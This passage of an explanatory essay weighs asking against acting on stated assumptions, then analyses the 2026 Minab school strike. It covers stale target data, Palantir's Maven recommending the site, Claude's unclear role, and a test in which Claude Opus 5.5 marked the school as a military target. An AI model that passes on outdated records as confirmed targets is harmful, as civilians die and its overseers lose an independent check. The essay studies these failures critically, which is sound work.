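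Instead of asking, a model can state its assumption and proceed in a way that is easy to reverse. The chatbot could draft the loan officer's report on the spouse and write at the top that it took "partner" to mean the spouse. Suppose this assumption has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, and an officer who immediately notices the mistake loses 5 minutes. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 5, or 1 minute, which is less than the 2 minutes a question would take. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. When users could correct its answers afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking had no benefit over acting immediately.

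Stating the assumption works only if the user reads the note. If the officer overlooks a wrong assumption half the time and then loses the full 50 minutes, the expected loss rises to 5.5 minutes, and asking is better. In this example, stating the assumption is better only if the officer misses fewer than one in nine wrong assumptions. The model must also drop the assumption fully when the user corrects it, which the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment often failed to do.

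Stating an assumption lets the user correct it only if the action can be reversed. An agent asked to clean up a downloads folder can move files to the trash, where the user can restore them for 30 days, but the user can't restore files that the agent permanently deletes. In Pochampally's test, the models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act without asking when the action was irreversible. Many of those comparisons also changed something else, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models tested followed it at least 97% of the time. An employer can therefore set a rule, such as asking before every permanent deletion, instead of relying on the agent to weigh the risk correctly.

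## When does acting on an inferred or outdated fact become dangerous?

Acting on an outdated fact is more dangerous when the action can't be undone, as with a missile strike, than when it may be reversible, as with deleting a file that has a backup. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to several news investigations, US target data still described the building as part of a naval base, although it had been separate from the base for about ten years. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

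### How the old label survived

Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation for a partisan newsletter, dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017. It also describes a 2018 commercial satellite image that shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

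The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on *Los Angeles Times* reporting, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the information. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

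Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe how such a site usually becomes a target. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the US has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers check the targets again a day or two before a strike. If they see anything odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab. The Decoder mentions another, optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether CENTCOM used that either.

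Three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's account of the CNN report. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site and linked this partly to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Erfan, CENTCOM's team for this work has shrunk from ten people to one.

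Reported death tolls differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab. The Public's Radio reported at least 165 deaths, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180.

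By March, press reports said a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the full report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026), but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September. In October, Bloomberg reported a plan to delay publication until after the midterm elections. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on October 20 that the investigation was ongoing (quoted in Rupar, 2026). The elections took place on November 3, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the campaign.

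### Did AI cause the mistake?

The main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, and can suggest and rank targets. Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than Maven. They said officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

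Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review, who said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day because military records still labelled it an IRGC facility. They also said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Erfan adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

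These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven apparently passed it on in a recommendation, and people approved the strike. Whether AI was a cause depends on whether slower work by hand would have led someone to look at a recent image, or planners would have taken the same site from the old list anyway. The published evidence doesn't settle this, and some of the people quoted have an interest in the answer. Officers may prefer to blame the software, and software companies the data. Erfan's title, in which the Pentagon blames AI, is too strong, because the investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

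Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes its job as scanning and summarising documents. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. None of these accounts establishes that Claude processed any document about the school. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 to 72% of trials in a November simulation by the evaluation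 company Vals. The simulation is little help in reconstructing the events of February because Vals did not assess real-world targeting accuracy, as *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out.

### What the old record could reveal

A program that receives only the entry "naval facility" can use the entry's age to estimate the chance that it is wrong, but no amount of reasoning can identify which of the buildings with that entry have since become schools.

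Newer evidence could have shown before the strike that the building in Minab was a school. The fence, the separate entrance and the playground were visible from above, the analyst had written a note, and Albergotti mentions a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But the information didn't reach the people who made the decision. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened because "it was obviously old info". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument depends on better information having been available, and the reporting suggests that it was.

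The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports, however, that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence went up and after the 2018 image that shows a playground. If the date is right, the military's file contained a clue, and a careful analyst or a good image-recognition model might have found the school without any new data. A model that read only the written label would still have missed it.

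### Conditions that make a wrong record dangerous

Most outdated records do little damage. A bank that sends a letter to an old address can send another. The expected loss from acting on a record that may be wrong is

expected loss = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the record is wrong, *d* is the chance that someone catches the error in time, and *L* is the harm that remains even after the error comes to light. The bank's *L* is the price of a stamp and some delay. In a missile strike it can be more than a hundred lives, because nobody can undo any of the harm, so even a tiny chance of an uncaught error is serious.

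An unmarked gap makes *d* smaller because reviewers don't know where to look. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong and reviewers have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will find one of the ten on average. If 100 records carry a visible warning, including all ten wrong ones, reviewers can find all ten in the same time.

A program's output can also hide gaps that are visible in its input. If a target list has the same kind of entry for a site that analysts confirmed last week and one they last examined in 2013, a commander can't tell which information is older. Inferred facts cause a similar problem when a program stores them without marking them as inferred, because they then look the same as facts an analyst has confirmed. Suppose 98% of the buildings in naval compounds are military. A program that labels every such building "military" will be right 98% of the time,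 but it will be wrong about every civilian building.

Time matters because checking a record and acting on the result both take time. The check also has to use information from outside that record, or *d* stays at zero. The pneumonia project described earlier is a useful comparison with Minab. Its model wrongly ranked asthma patients as low-risk, but doctors recognized the mistake from their own knowledge before any hospital acted on it.

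| Condition | Minab strike | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing marks the gap | Only partly true, since sources describe warnings about old intelligence | True |
| The output looks equally certain either way | Probably true | True |
| Nobody can undo the harm | True | True |
| There is little time to check | True just before the strike, but not in earlier years | False |
| Checks rely on the same record | Apparently true of several checks | False, since doctors knew how hospitals treated asthma |

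The pneumonia model met the first three conditions and did no harm, so those three aren't enough to cause a disaster. The researchers had time and an independent check, and we can't tell from one comparison which mattered more. But time alone is probably not enough to prevent a disaster. In the Minab case, about seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, and repeated reviews in peacetime did not correct the entry.

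Minab also shows that a gap in the data can be dangerous even when it is marked. If CNN's sources are right, planners could see that some intelligence needed checking and went ahead anyway. The warnings may have been hard to use because too few pointed to real errors. For example, if half of 1,000 records are old enough to trigger a warning and ten of those are wrong, only one warning in 50 points to a real error. The reports don't give the number of targets that carried warnings, so this is only a possible explanation.

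### When every check uses the same source

Several layers of review should make a mistake very unlikely if each reviewer's misses are unrelated to the others'. If ten records are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors they see, on average two errors get past the first reviewer, 0.4 get past the second and 0.08 get past the third. But if all three reviewers rely on the same database entry, which wrongly lists a site as a "naval facility", all ten errors pass all three reviews.

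Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. Suppose all three reviewers have only the old entry for the same five of the ten sites, and fresh evidence for the others. The errors at the first five sites always get through. Of the other five errors, about 0.04 get through on average, for a total of 5.04. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind would lower the total only to about 5.01. One recent photograph of each of the first five sites could remove most of the remaining errors.

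At Minab, the lawyers, the reviewers and Maven may have looked like separate safeguards. Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's recommendation was based on records with the same old label. A commander who saw that Maven had recommended the site and reviewers had approved it could easily have counted two confirmations, when both came from one old entry. It isn't publicly known which records each reviewer consulted, so some of the checks may have been more independent.

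People can also rely on a check that nobody is making. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Palantir says finding such faults was not its responsibility. If both accounts are accurate, the staff may have checked less carefully because they believed the software was doing it. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

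### Small error rates and large numbers

An error rate that seems low for one decision can cause many deaths over thousands of decisions. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of the target records were wrong, each record led to one strike and no check caught the errors, more than 10 strikes would be misdirected in the first 24 hours and 130 within the month. The 1% is invented for illustration, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

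If each of 1,000 target records has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of no misdirected strike, planners would need fewer than about one wrong record in 1,400. With only 20 targets and the same 1% error rate, the chance of no mistake is about 82%. A planner who has made few mistakes in small operations could therefore still be badly prepared for a large one.

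More targets also leave less time for each. If 100 analysts each work 12 hours before a campaign begins, they can spend 12 hours on each of 100 targets, but only 72 minutes on each of 1,000. In March, Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions, but AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. If software speeds up target selection and people still check targets at the old pace, either the checks cause delays or people skip some of them.

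But some checks are quick. If twenty analysts divided up 1,000 sites and spent ten minutes on each, looking at a recent image and searching for the address online, they would finish in a little over eight hours. Albergotti's sources say that the Minab compound would have been on a list prepared well before the war, so analysts could have done this work in advance. Ten minutes per site wouldn't expose every mistake, but it might have been enough to identify a school with a painted playground and a business listing.

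AI could lower the error rate as well as raise the number of strikes. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which in his view have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though some are horrific. But he acknowledges that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Suppose better software cuts the share of strikes based on wrong records from 1% to 0.5%, but also lets commanders strike 3,000 targets instead of 1,000. Misdirected strikes then rise from 10 to 15, and more civilians die even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

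### Using AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps.

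These changes address the right problem to the extent that they bring in new evidence. A language model that rereads the old entry and confirms that it is consistent adds no new evidence, because an outdated entry can still be consistent. A program that compares the entry with a recent image can find a new fence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and such a program catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the 990 correct ones. It raises about 58 alarms, and roughly one in seven is real. Analysts could investigate that many within hours, and would have more reason to take each alarm seriously than if the program flagged every old record.

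A better check can still make people careless. If analysts catch half of ten errors on their own, five get through. Adding a program that independently catches 60% of errors reduces the number to two. But if the analysts stop looking because they trust the program, four get through, and most of the program's benefit is lost.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school, someone still has to change the official entry. Otherwise, the next person who uses the database in other software will find the old label. The analyst's warning in 2019 failed in much the same way. Some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry that old intelligence could cause deadly errors.

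A stricter rule would keep any site off the strike list until someone attached a recent image and confirmed the site's current use. Planners in a hurry could not click past it the way they reportedly clicked past the earlier warnings. It would delay some strikes on real military sites. It would also fail to protect a school that had recently moved into an old barracks and had no playground, new fence or online listing. A new satellite image of that building would look just like the old one, so planners could learn of the children only from someone who had seen them there.
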